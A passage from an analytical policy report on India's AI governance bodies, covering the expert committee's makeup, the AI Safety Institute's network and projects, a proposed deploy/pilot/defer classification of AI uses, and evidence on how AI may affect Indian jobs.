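Having the secretary chair the committee has some merit. Governments often ignore expert committees, and a chair who runs the ministry can take the committee's advice to the minister and assign staff to follow it up. MeitY could keep most of this benefit by making the secretary an ordinary member and letting one of the professors chair.

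The industry seats raise a more familiar conflict of interest. The committee has to find gaps in regulation, and closing a gap often costs companies money. Industry bodies hold half the seats, and two of the three are closely related, since Nasscom founded DSCI. Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026) points out that the committee is only advisory and that the AIGEG and the ministries make the final decisions. This limits the risk, but ministers will often have to work with the options their advisers give them.

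Industry bodies don't always oppose rules. IANS's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026) reports that Nasscom and a project of the UN human rights office called for practical, rights-based AI governance in June 2026, after a closed-door meeting that included civil society. Companies also know which systems are in use and what a new rule would cost them, and officials need that information.

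The larger problem is that the committee reserves no seat for a trade union, a civil society group, a lawyer or an independent security researcher who might contradict the other members. If Nasscom's representative said that a shift-scheduling tool had made workers more productive, no member would have the job of asking how it had affected their hours and pay. Startups have no seat of their own either.

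MeitY has not answered this criticism directly. Its April statement describes the members as "a carefully selected group of experts" from research, industry and digital policy, and says the arrangement should make decisions more coherent. MeitY could point out that the Guidelines asked for a small committee. Six people can meet at shorter notice and speak more freely than thirty, and they can invite a lawyer or a union official when they need one.

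MeitY's committee on deepfakes, set up after a court order in November 2024, was fairly small but had a wider membership than the TPEC. According to CeRAI, its nine members included Ravindran and a representative of DSCI, but also a legal representative and the director of the government's cybercrime centre. The court told the committee to consult victims of deepfakes as well as internet companies, and to report within three months if possible. MeitY gave the TPEC no deadline and did not require it to consult anyone.

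The committee is hard to judge by results because none are public. In April, Tech Observer noted that MeitY had not announced the committee's first meetings or priorities. A limited search up to early December 2026 found no report of a meeting, paper or recommendation. The committee may have briefed the group in private, as its terms allow.

### The AI Safety Institute

Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, asked in December 2024 whether the government saw its planned safety institute as an adviser rather than a regulator. The written reply, MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), covers graphics processors, fellowships and the locations of 27 data laboratories, but does not answer his question. It also says the government had consulted companies, academics, civil society and international bodies on how the institute should work.

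Vaishnaw announced the institute the following month. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), it would develop safety research based on Indian data and suited to the country's languages and social conditions. The Guidelines later gave the institute no enforcement powers, so the answer to O'Brien's question was that it would be an adviser.

The institute is organised as a network, with the IndiaAI Mission as the hub and universities, companies and other partners as the spokes. When IndiaAI invited applications in May 2025, it explained that each partner is supposed to set up its own "cell" and carry out work allocated by the institute. It later extended the deadline to July. No public list of the chosen partners has been found. Ravindran's centre, CeRAI, has a web page titled *AISI (AI Safety Institute)*, but the page gives no details of any role.

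A network suits a country where expertise is spread over many universities, and a partner in Chennai may be better able to test a Tamil chatbot than an office in Delhi. A network may be slower in an emergency, since the hub has to find a partner with the right skills and agree on the work. The design also leaves the institute inside MeitY, because a division of a MeitY corporation runs the IndiaAI Mission. The ministry therefore controls the institute, and it also chairs the expert committee and the group.

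Under the Guidelines, the institute would test AI systems, draft standards, explain how existing laws apply to AI, train officials and represent India in the international network of safety institutes. It would also give the TPEC and the governance group risk assessments, policy recommendations and updates on how well companies were complying. The committee wrote that the institute would need adequate resources and a dedicated secretariat.

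### What the institute has produced

Most of the visible work consists of research projects. The IndiaAI Mission had already chosen eight by December 2024, before Vaishnaw announced the institute, so they are only partly the institute's achievement. They include:

- a project at IIT Jodhpur on "machine unlearning", which means making a trained model forget particular data
- a project at the National Institute of Technology in Raipur to reduce bias in healthcare systems
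- ParakhAI, a set of open-source tools from the organisation Civic Data Labs that lets the people affected by an algorithm help to audit it
- Track-LLM, a framework from Amrita university and the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre for testing the risks of large language models

A second round added five projects on deepfake detection, bias and the security testing of generative AI, according to Tech Observer's *IndiaAI selects five AI projects for deepfake detection*. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still described the tools and frameworks as under development.

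These projects could eventually help the TPEC. An auditing tool, for instance, would help it check a company's claims about a hiring system. But the projects are not a programme for testing the most capable models, and there is no known published test of such a model by the institute. In Britain, by contrast, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced in October 2026 that the country had secured access to the latest generation of models and that its AI Security Institute was evaluating them, according to webindia123's *Build machines that serve us* (2026).

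Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article, appeared in October 2026, twenty months after the government had announced such an institute. The previous month, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) quoted two industry specialists who disagreed about how much binding regulation India needs but agreed that it needs independent testing. One of them, Srinivas Padmanabhuni, is chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, which would presumably gain business from more testing. But he has a good reason for wanting even foreign models tested in India. They may handle Indian accents badly or treat people differently by caste, and a foreign laboratory may not check for either.

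Others have begun this work without the institute. In August 2026 AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, and the company Josh Talks AI launched a platform that tests AI systems on skills including Indian languages, accents and legal reasoning, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). The TPEC could use the results, and having two professors on the committee should make it easy to find people who can interpret them.

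### The missing link to the group

The Guidelines are the main document connecting the institute to the two new bodies, but they only make recommendations. Neither of MeitY's April memoranda mentions the institute. It has no seat on the AIGEG or the TPEC, no duty to send them risk assessments and no right to put an urgent finding on their agenda.

MeitY's secretary could arrange all of this informally, since the institute belongs to the same ministry. But if the institute's testers found a serious fault in a model that MeitY had paid an Indian company to build, they would have to report it through MeitY. Such a finding would be harder to withhold if the TPEC's terms of reference gave the institute the right to brief the whole committee.

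## Sorting AI uses into deploy, pilot and defer

The AIGEG's eighth task is to sort uses of AI by how ready India is for them. MeitY told the group to use "categories such as" deploy, pilot and defer, and gave it four criteria: data availability, skills, legal frameworks and capacity for labour adjustment. MeitY did not define the categories, and the words "such as" let the group add others.

Tech Observer's *Centre forms AI governance body to assess job impact, frame policy* defines "deploy" as ready for adoption, "pilot" as needing limited testing, and "defer" as a use for which the law, the data or workers' skills are not yet adequate. These are press interpretations, not official definitions, and they omit the effect on workers, which was the most important reason for deferral to the finance ministry's economists.

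### The economists' reasons and examples

Besides the threat to jobs, the economists gave two other reasons in the Economic Survey for taking AI in stages.

The same technology can help or harm depending on how people use it. The economists thought AI could do a lot for education if it supplemented teachers and students, but not if it replaced students' own thinking. A school system that took this view might deploy a lesson-planning tool for teachers and defer an essay-writing tool for pupils, even if both ran on the same model.

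The other is that India is adopting AI relatively late and can learn from countries that went first. Waiting is worth more when a decision is difficult to reverse, and the economists argued that early adopters had committed themselves to energy-intensive systems and large debts that are now hard to back out of.

The chapter does not put any real product into a category, but it describes several Indian projects that look like candidates for "deploy" or "pilot". These include thermal imaging that screens for breast cancer in the south, portable devices that screen for oral cancer in the east, and sensors that warn of landslides in the Himalayas. These tools mostly do work that nobody was doing before, often because there were too few specialists, so they threaten few jobs.

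The economists also listed uses they thought India should restrict in any case, including predictive policing, facial recognition and software that infers people's emotions. They wanted the AI Safety Institute to set these limits, and did not suggest that better data or more training would make the uses acceptable. "Defer" is a poor label for uses the government never wants to allow, so if the AIGEG took this part of the chapter seriously, it would need a fourth category for prohibited uses.

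### What evidence each test needs

**Data availability.** An AI crop adviser for Indian farmers needs records of soils, weather, pests and prices in Bihar as well as Punjab. The group would want to know which datasets exist, how old and accurate they are, and whether developers may use them. Its members hold much of this information. NITI Aayog runs the National Data and Analytics Platform, which covers 52 ministries and 31 sectors, according to the Press Information Bureau (PIB). MeitY's IndiaAI Mission runs AIKosh, a shared library of datasets and models.

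Ministries also began to assess their own data at a workshop in April 2026, according to Prasada's reply to the Lok Sabha, reported in Webindia123's *Centre has approved 58 AI Centres of Excellence* (2026). The group could ask for the results. It would have more trouble getting such information from banks, private hospitals and call centres, which hold the relevant data and have no duty to describe it to the group.

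**Skills.** A nurse who uses a cancer-screening device has to know when to doubt it, and the official who buys it has to know what to ask the seller. Most of the government's figures count training places and courses:

- more than 176 courses on AI and emerging technologies on iGOT Karmayogi, the training platform for civil servants, according to FinTech BizNews' *AI Capabilities Fit To Local Languages, Use-Cases* (2026)
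- 543 approved data and AI laboratories in vocational institutes and polytechnics, according to Webindia123
- 686 fellowships for students, according to the same report

None of these numbers shows whether the nurse can use the device. Surveys of employers are a little more informative. The consultancy Aon found that companies were adopting AI faster than they were preparing their workers for it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Adoption Grows in India, but Workforce Readiness Still Lags* (2026). For better evidence, the group would have to ask the education and skills ministries.

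**Legal frameworks.** This test could mean that the law permits a use, or that it protects the people the use might harm. Hiring software passes easily on the first reading, since no Indian statute forbids it, but does worse on the second because the laws against discrimination in hiring are patchy. The second reading makes more sense as a measure of readiness. To apply it, the group would need to know who is liable when the software goes wrong and whether a regulator has the powers and staff to act. Regulators and the law ministry are best placed to answer those questions.

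Any legal score the group gives now might also need revising once India has an AI law. Vaishnaw said on 8 October 2026 that a consultation paper on regulating AI would appear within a month, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). MeitY has since blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times.

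To assess **capacity for labour adjustment**, the group would need to know how many people might lose work, where they live, what else they could do and who would help them. The labour ministry has the register of informal workers. The statistics ministry runs the National Sample Surveys and has started short surveys to get economic and social data more often, according to Prokerala's *Govt modernises National Sample Surveys with digital platforms, AI-enabled chatbot* (2026). State governments know about local retraining. Neither the two ministries nor the state governments have a seat on the group. In April, officials told Aryan that the government planned consultations to identify the affected job profiles.

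The labour test often gives the opposite result from the tests for data, skills and law. A company with years of recorded calls, skilled engineers and clear legal advice is well prepared to automate its call centre, but for the same reasons it could dismiss its staff quickly. The labour test may therefore matter more for uses that do well on the other three.

None of the four tests covers whether the product works. An AI crop adviser trained on good data could still recommend the wrong pesticide. The TPEC or the AI Safety Institute could supply test results, but MeitY did not list accuracy or safety among the grounds for classification.

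### What the group would have to decide first

The group must first decide what to classify. A white paper from CeRAI, Ravindran's research centre, argues that AI rarely replaces a whole job and more often automates a bundle of tasks within it, according to Prokerala's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026). The researchers separate jobs in which people mostly check the machine's work from those in which people still lead and AI helps them. A single label for "AI in call centres" would be too crude because that category covers both. Labelling every product would be precise, but ten senior officials could not keep up.

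MeitY also did not say who would score each use. The TPEC could do it and send the results to the AIGEG for approval. Ministries could instead classify their own projects, with the AIGEG checking a sample. This would be faster, but a ministry that wants a project to go ahead is likely to score it generously.

MeitY also did not set review dates. AI models improve within months, and a training programme or a new law can remove an obstacle within a year or two. A decision to defer should therefore include a review date and a list of what has to change, because without them it could become a ban that nobody had argued for.

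The remaining gaps are the weight given to each test and the cut-off score for each category. These can decide which category a use falls into.

### An invented example

Suppose the group scores each use from 0 (not ready) to 3 (fully ready) on every test. A final score of 2 or more means "deploy", a score from 1 to just under 2 means "pilot", and anything under 1 means "defer". The scores below are made up for illustration.

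| | Data | Skills | Law | Labour adjustment | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop advice for farmers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.25: deploy | 1: pilot |
| Call-centre automation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.0: deploy | 0: defer |

Crop advice has a low data score because records for small farms are sparse, but it replaces few workers. Call-centre automation has plenty of data and skilled staff to support it, but the workers it would replace have few other job options in the towns where the centres operate.

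With the same view of the facts, the group would deploy both crop advice and call-centre automation if it averaged the scores, but would pilot crop advice and defer call-centre automation if it went by the lowest score.

If labour adjustment counts double, call centres average (3 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 1.6, which puts them in "pilot". Crop advice averages 2.4 and stays in "deploy". The same four scores can therefore put call-centre automation in any of the three categories.

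What the group scores as a single use matters as much. Suppose the group separately scores software that suggests answers to call-centre workers, and gives it 3, 3, 2 and 3 because the workers keep their jobs. The average is 2.75 and the lowest score is 2, so the software passes under either rule. A company could then deploy it while the group deferred software that replaces the workers.

The lowest-score rule seems closer to what the economists wanted. Good data does not help a dismissed worker find a job, and a clear law does not make up for missing soil records, so it is odd to let a high score offset a low one. But one doubtful score can delay a useful product, and the labour score will probably be the most doubtful of the four. The group could reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence for a score of 0 than for any other score.

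### How the EU sorts AI

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by the harm they could do to people's safety and rights. It bans some practices outright, puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, requires certain other systems to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most of the rest alone.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The current timetable is:

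- **Banned practices:** AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists two additions from 2 December 2026, covering systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.
- **High-risk systems:** the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as education, employment and border control, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).
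- **Disclosure:** companies have had to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot since 2 August 2026, a date that the amendment did not move, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company.

The two methods can rank the same uses in nearly the opposite order. If a bank in Dublin replaces its call-centre staff with a chatbot, its main extra duty under the Act is likely to be telling customers that they are talking to a machine. The number of jobs lost does not affect the chatbot's category there, but in India it could be enough to put the chatbot in "defer".

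The EU classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk because it can unfairly shut people out of work. The same software might do rather well on India's four tests. Large employers have plenty of old applications to train it on, recruiters can learn to use it, and it replaces few of them. It would probably fail only the legal test, and only if the group took that test to be about protection.

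EU categories are also meant to last. Hiring software remains high-risk even after recruiters are trained to use it, whereas an Indian label should change as the country becomes better prepared. The EU's categories carry legal duties, with fines for companies that ignore them. The 2026 amendment postponed some of those duties, so companies can keep selling high-risk systems in the meantime. An Indian decision to defer would postpone the use itself if the decision were binding.

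The group could combine the methods by first removing uses that are too harmful at any level of readiness, then sorting the rest by the four tests.

### Whom "defer" could bind

The government could apply the classification to its own spending without a new law. It already attaches similar conditions to some AI grants. Prasada told the Lok Sabha on 1 April that in one programme involving hospitals, a project gets no money until an ethics committee has cleared it, according to Lokmat Times. Ministries could likewise refuse to fund or buy anything the group had deferred.

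For private companies, "defer" would only be advice unless a sectoral regulator or Parliament made it binding. Deccan Chronicle reports that 43% of the organisations in Aon's survey had already deployed AI and another 20% were running pilots. The group has no register of these systems, and a company can buy access to a foreign model over the internet in an afternoon.

The government therefore has the least control over the private service firms that worried the economists most. A rule on public spending might delay a chatbot for a government helpline, but it would not apply to a private bank.

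### Should India slow adoption at all?

The case for pacing is mostly that a slow loss of jobs does less harm than a sudden one. If call centres in a small city shrink over ten years, many workers will retire or move to other jobs, and younger people will train for something else. If the centres close within a year, thousands of people will look for work in the same place at once, many of them without savings or social security. A delay reduces output for now, but a company that has shut its centre is unlikely to reopen it if the closure harms the city.

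Pilots can also produce evidence that India lacks. Prokerala's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026) reports that the telecommunications department and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, held a workshop in October 2026 on what an AI sandbox would need to let developers check fairness, robustness and safety before scaling up. A pilot under the AIGEG would also have to record what happened to workers' jobs, hours and pay. Otherwise it would show that the software worked but would not help the group score the labour test.

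Critics of deferral can point to the economic gains India would lose. According to Webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026), Vincent Belinga, a senior economist at the World Bank, argued in October that India should focus on spreading existing AI applications through the economy and invest only selectively in the most advanced models. IANS's *Nearly half of India's workforce could benefit from AI as productivity tool* (2026) reports a study's forecast that generative AI will change how Indians work more than it will destroy jobs. If these forecasts are right, deferring a useful tool would keep wages and output lower than they could be. The finance ministry's economists acknowledged this risk when they warned that delay could trap firms in low productivity.

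This is a good argument against deferring most uses, but a weaker one against classifying them. Belinga's advice is compatible with a long "deploy" list, which might speed up adoption by making it easier for a cautious official to justify a purchase. The forecast that nearly half of non-farm workers will use AI as a tool is little help in predicting what will happen to the other half, or whether the losses will fall on a few cities. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) say that wider adoption and its consequences are a more immediate concern for India than the dangers of the most advanced models, which gives some support to both sides.

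Deferral is less likely to protect jobs that serve foreign clients, because those clients can automate the work whatever India decides. It has a better chance of protecting jobs in services that Indians buy from one another, and the best chance in the government's own offices, where it needs no new law.

### No published classification by December 2026

Searches up to 6 December 2026 found no list of uses that the AIGEG had classified, and no scoring method or timetable for producing one.

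The nearest thing to such a sorting is a government list of 762 possible uses of AI across 62 ministries and departments, which MeitY described to the Lok Sabha on 29 July. Webindia123 credits the IndiaAI Mission with compiling it, while EconoTimes' *India Identifies 762 Government Problem Statements for Potential AI Solutions* (2026) credits the Cabinet Secretariat, the office that coordinates between ministries. Neither account mentions the AIGEG. The entries describe problems that AI might help to solve, and the government has set no date for choosing among them.

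Prasada also said in the July reply that the IndiaAI Mission had "pathways from ideation to pilot deployment and scale". These stages resemble the group's categories, but they describe a project's progress rather than the country's readiness for it. According to EconoTimes, the Mission's programmes had produced 62 prototypes and put 20 systems into use in public institutions by August, and the government did not match these prototypes and systems to the 762 entries.

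Meanwhile, ministries are deploying AI without waiting for its uses to be classified. By February 2026, the railways were using a system that detects elephants near the track on 141 kilometres of route and had awarded contracts for another 981. In May, the department that handles public grievances launched Samadhan Didi, a voice chatbot that can speak 22 languages and works out which ministry should receive a complaint.

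The elephant detector would probably pass all four tests under any scoring rule. The chatbot is less certain to pass, since it may take over work that clerks and helpline staff do now. The group could start with cases like these, because the government already holds the data, employs the staff and decides whether to expand the systems.

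## Assessing the effect of AI on Indian jobs

The AIGEG has to know whose work AI could take over before it can judge whether India's workers could adjust to a given use of AI. Two of the tasks MeitY gave it should produce this information. The ten-year roadmap has to cover the jobs and places affected and the extent of automation and augmentation. The transition plans in the advance assessments have to allow for informality, skills and region.

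The roadmap covers the whole country, while an advance assessment could cover a single decision, such as whether the railways should replace enquiry clerks with a chatbot. MeitY did not prescribe a method for either. Economists usually start by estimating how much of each occupation's work AI could do.

### Adding up the exposed work

Economists call a task "exposed" if AI could do it, or could greatly speed it up. To estimate the exposure of a district, they multiply the number of workers in each occupation by the share of that occupation's tasks that AI can do, and then add up the results:

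Exposed work = sum over all occupations of (workers × share of tasks AI can do)

The answer is in full-time workers' worth of tasks. Here is an invented district with 100,000 workers:

| | Workers | Share of tasks AI can do | Exposed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre staff | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 5% | 4,500 |
| Whole district | 100,000 | 10.5% | 10,500 |

Call-centre staff are a tenth of the workforce but account for 57% of the exposed work, or 6,000 of 10,500 workers' worth of tasks. The rest is spread thinly over many people, such as shopkeepers who could let software do their accounts, and few of them would lose their livelihoods. If the government could afford only one retraining centre, it should probably build it near the call centres.

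The result depends heavily on the 5% figure. If the true figure is 10%, the exposed work outside the call centres doubles to 9,000 and the call centres' share of the total falls to 40%. Small errors in low scores matter a lot in India because most people there work in low-scoring occupations.

*The Privilege of Exposure* (Mishra, 2026) shows that much of the data already exists. Mishra matched three published indices of exposure to AI to the 130 occupation groups in the 2025 Periodic Labour Force Survey, the official household survey of employment. One index scores occupations by the abilities they require. Another uses the share of tasks that a language model with suitable tools could help a person finish in half the time. The third, from the International Labour Organization (ILO), draws partly on Polish data about tasks. The three rank occupations in much the same order, but none is based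 on what Indian workers do at work.

The sample is also small for local estimates. It has 449,041 employed people, and India has almost 800 districts, so it averages about 560 people per district, or four per occupation group in each district. The AIGEG would have to pool several years of data or merge similar occupations to get usable district figures.

In Mishra's data, 55% of workers have farm or "elementary" occupations, such as construction labour, where exposure to AI is close to zero on all three indices. Graduates are much more exposed. On the ILO index, about 17% of their work falls into the two most exposed bands, compared with 4% for all workers.

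### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

If "exposed" means that AI halves the time a task takes, the call centres in the example would save only 3,000 workers' worth of time. They could use it to cut staff, answer calls faster or take on more clients, so the 6,000 is not a forecast of dismissals.

Even if AI fully took over 60% of the work, the number of jobs lost would depend on demand. The centres would need 4,000 people to handle the same number of calls, but if lower prices brought in two and a half times as many calls, they would still need all 10,000. Such growth is hard to imagine for a bank's existing helpline, but less so for a company competing for foreign contracts.

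Adoption also takes time and money, and a chatbot has to be very cheap to undercut an Indian clerk. Mishra stresses that the indices measure what AI could do, not what companies have adopted. CeRAI's white paper on AI and jobs separates the levels of task, job, occupation and labour-market outcome. According to Prokerala, it lists regulation and the cost of access to AI among the factors that determine how much of a job companies automate. The exposure sum measures only the task level, but the AIGEG has to plan for the labour-market outcome.

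Exposure can even be a sign of a good job. Mishra found that salaried graduates earned about 20% more for each additional standard deviation of exposure on the ability-based index. Clerical workers in the most automatable jobs did not share this advantage. Graduates from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the groups at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, were less exposed than upper-caste graduates in the same district. One reason is that a quarter of the Scheduled Caste graduates and a third of the Scheduled Tribe graduates did farm or elementary work. If the AIGEG ranked people only by their risk of displacement, it would count these graduates as safe, although they are badly placed to benefit from AI.

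*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of more than nine million American job advertisements, found that an occupation's exposure to AI also changes over time, because employers rewrite the tasks within a job as well as hiring for different jobs. A ten-year roadmap would therefore need new exposure scores every year or two.

### Informal workers and lost local spending

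The household survey includes informal workers, but the exposure calculation describes them poorly. Mishra's analysis uses each person's main occupation, so a farmer who earns extra money from data entry counts as a farmer, with almost no exposure. A freelance translator whose orders fall by half still has an occupation, may still count as employed, and has no employer to report a dismissal.

The sum also leaves out people who depend on exposed workers as customers. Suppose 3,000 of the call-centre workers lose their jobs, and each had spent 10,000 rupees a month at local businesses. Those businesses lose 30 million rupees a month. If 20,000 rupees of monthly sales supports one worker, another 1,500 people could lose their livelihoods. They might be cooks, drivers and cleaners, whose tasks AI can hardly do. These numbers are invented, but any town that relies on one industry would face this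 effect. A transition plan that only retrained dismissed call-centre staff would not help these other workers.

Language also makes the estimate harder. The CeRAI researchers say AI tends to perform worse when people mix languages or express subtle shades of meaning in an Indian language, according to *AI導入でインドの若手雇用に危機、IITマドラス校が白書で警鐘* (Deshmukh, 2026), a Japanese-language summary of press coverage. A call centre serving rural customers in Bhojpuri and Hindi may therefore be less exposed, for now, than one serving Americans in English, although the staff have the same job title.

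### The Economic Survey on job losses and the IT industry

The finance ministry's economists found little sign of mass job losses when they reviewed the research for the Economic Survey of January 2026, but the studies they cited were foreign. One, from Yale University's Budget Lab, found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole. Another found that most Danish workers benefited from AI.

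They also cited Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's 2025 study of American payrolls as showing only a minor difference in job prospects between more and less exposed occupations. This plays down the study's best-known finding, that employment of people in their early twenties fell in the most exposed occupations relative to others.

The economists ran their own analysis of American professional, business and information services from March 2016 to July 2025. After December 2022, shortly following ChatGPT's release, employment in these services was higher than their model would otherwise have predicted, but each additional unit of output came with fewer added jobs than before. They did not find the same change in the rest of the private sector. They called the change a structural shift and did not claim that AI had caused it.

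The economists' main worry for India was that its IT industry could lose its cost advantage. Foreign companies hired Indian firms largely because Indian programmers cost less than their own. If software can do the work, the wage difference matters less, and the economists warned of "hollowing out India's core value proposition" if the industry adapts too slowly. They did not estimate how many contracts or jobs could be lost. Outlook Business' *Economic Survey Flags Risks to India's IT Cost Advantage* adds that the industry had already been hiring fewer new graduates for several years.

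### Evidence from Indian and South Asian hiring

The World Bank linked generative AI to a 20% fall in monthly listings for white-collar jobs in South Asia, according to Vision IAS's *GenAI led to 20% fall in white-collar job listings in S Asia* (2025). The fall mostly affected moderately educated young workers, including call-centre agents and software developers. Listings are an imperfect measure of employment, since companies also advertise less when fewer staff leave.

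The share of job listings that mentioned AI rose from 2.9% to 6.5% between January 2023 and March 2025, according to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*, which uses a database of 28 million listings. That is good news for people with AI skills, but former call-centre agents are unlikely to have them.

Growing demand did not protect every job in outsourced business services, the industry that includes call centres. A World Bank (2026) presentation reports that rapid adoption of AI in the industry accompanied a surge in exports, but also job losses among younger workers with upper-middling skills.

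*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) follows 13 listed Indian IT companies over the financial years 2010 to 2025. After 2022, yearly net hiring at the companies more exposed to AI fell from 8.3% to 3.1% of staff. Companies that specialise in engineering and research, which were less exposed, kept hiring at about 7.7%.

The statistical evidence for an AI effect is weaker than those averages suggest. The estimated effect of exposure on hiring was tiny and imprecise across all 180 yearly observations. It was larger and statistically significant in the subset with better data, at about four percentage points of hiring for each standard deviation of exposure. Thirteen companies is a small sample, and foreign clients may have cut back on coding work after the pandemic for reasons unrelated to AI. But an earlier wave of cloud computing and machine learning had no such effect, which makes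 it a little more likely that language models were responsible.

The largest survey of the industry comes from the Delhi think tank ICRIER. Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Jobs*, report the answers of 651 respondents at IT firms in ten cities, collected between November 2025 and January 2026:

- 65% said their firm was hiring fewer people since it adopted AI, and 24% said it was hiring more.
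- 55% reported a fall in entry-level employment over two years, and 35% a rise.
- For mid-level staff, 42% reported a rise and 25% a fall.
- 82% reported no change in senior employment.

The researchers conclude that AI has slowed hiring but has not reduced total employment, which was still growing according to national statistics. They also find that demand grew most for some of the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software developers and statisticians, and take this to mean that AI mostly helps skilled technical workers.

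I find the first conclusion more convincing than the second. The link between exposure and demand rests on 14 occupations, and the same respondents judged both exposure and demand. Of the 1,928 business divisions they named as most affected by AI, 38% had increased their output with a smaller team. The researchers count this as AI augmenting labour, but such a division also needs fewer people.

OpenAI, which sells AI to companies like these, supported the study, and that is a reason to be careful with the study's reassuring passages. But OpenAI's support probably doesn't explain the fall in entry-level jobs, which other studies also found.

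A hiring slowdown hurts people who don't appear in layoff figures because they were never hired. A 22-year-old who would have joined an IT company in 2021 may now take a delivery job or stay at home. The CeRAI white paper argues that even the entry-level jobs that survive will change, according to webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026). As Deshmukh summarises the paper, junior staff used to learn judgement by resetting passwords, checking simple contracts and writing routine code. If AI does all that, companies could have junior staff supervise the AI, or they could hire fewer of them. The paper leaves open which they will do.

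### NITI Aayog's two futures for 2031

The nearest thing India has to a jobs roadmap predates the AIGEG by six months. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), prepared with Nasscom and the consultancy BCG, gives two scenarios for technology services and customer service:

| | Jobs in 2023 | 2031, business as usual | 2031, with prompt action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology services | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
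| Customer service | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

In more than 35 pilot projects with clients, BCG found that AI raised productivity in software development by 10–20% overall and by 50–60% for simple applications. The gain in running computer networks was under 10%. Software testers and first-line support staff are among the workers most likely to need new roles.

These gains are not quite enough to explain the worse scenario of 6 million workers, which seems to assume bigger gains or some loss of business. With a 20% gain, five people can do the work of six, so the industry would still need 6.3 to 6.7 million people if all of it improved that much and demand stayed flat.

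The better scenario is harder to check. NITI Aayog attributes the difference between the scenarios to quick action by government, companies and universities, above all on skills. Skilled workers would help Indian firms compete for new kinds of work, but training alone doesn't ensure that foreign clients will buy it. The expert council for the roadmap included executives from IBM, Infosys, Tech Mahindra, LTIMindtree and the call-centre company Teleperformance, but no trade union representatives.

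B.V.R. Subrahmanyam, who headed NITI Aayog when the roadmap appeared, was more optimistic. People Matters' *AI to create jobs not cut them* reports a speech in which he called AI "not a job destroyer but a job enhancer". The head of NITI Aayog and the Chief Economic Adviser both sit on the AIGEG, and their offices have started from rather different views of the problem.

### Is large displacement likely?

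In October 2026 an executive director of the World Bank Group said that AI put slightly over 4% of Indian jobs at risk, compared with a share in the mid-teens in most developed economies, according to Times of Oman's *Only 4% of Indian jobs at risk from AI disruption* (2026). Other published figures are much higher:

| Share of jobs | What the figure covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly over 4% | Indian jobs at risk of disruption from AI | Times of Oman |
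| 7% | South Asian jobs at high risk | Vision IAS |
| 8–12% | Indian non-farm jobs at meaningful risk of substitution (Goldman Sachs) | IANS |
| 25% | Indian jobs with "high exposure" to AI (International Monetary Fund) | NITI Aayog |
| Up to 70% | Indian jobs at high risk from automation and AI (ILO) | Outlook Business |

The first three figures are closer than they look. Farming employs roughly 45% of Indian workers, so 8–12% of non-farm jobs is about 4–7% of all jobs. The 25% figure refers to exposure to AI and includes people whom AI may help. The 70% figure covers all kinds of automation, and the article gives no date or method for it, so it is not much use for planning.

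People who doubt that AI will displace many Indian workers can point to the kind of work Indians do. Roy writes in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* that jobs in rich countries are over three times as likely as jobs in poorer countries to be open to automation by generative AI. Goldman Sachs expects less disruption in manufacturing, construction and mining because the work is physical, and expects AI to complement 42–48% of non-farm jobs. NITI Aayog recalls that Indian workers once went on strike against computers, which later gave the country its software industry. In ICRIER's survey, 44% of respondents expected no major change in employment, 28% expected growth and 27% expected a decline.

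The case for worry starts with the size of India's workforce. India has more than 550 million workers, so 4% is at least 22 million people, many of whom work in a few industries and cities. Goldman Sachs puts clerical workers at the highest risk, and Rediff's *How Generative AI Will Reshape India's Job Market* (2026) adds that IT-enabled services, which include call centres, are more exposed than other sectors. According to IANS's *Agriculture to health, India reaps AI gains* (2026), the World Bank's World Development Report 2026 also warned about call-centre and entry-level technology jobs, though it described AI saving Indian farmers hundreds of dollars.

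The reassuring evidence is also getting old. The study of listed companies ends with the 2025 financial year, and ICRIER's survey ended in January 2026. AI systems have since become much better at long office and programming tasks. ICRIER's researchers accept that they may have to revise their conclusions if the use of generative AI expands dramatically. The history of computers is only limited reassurance, because earlier software needed many people to write and test it, and AI now does some of that work.

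On this evidence, mass unemployment across India in the next few years looks unlikely, mainly because so many people do physical work. A long shortage of entry-level jobs for graduates in cities such as Bengaluru and Hyderabad looks quite likely, and may already have begun. The AIGEG would learn more about this shortage from how many new graduates companies hire each year than from layoffs.

### Reskilling and other remedies

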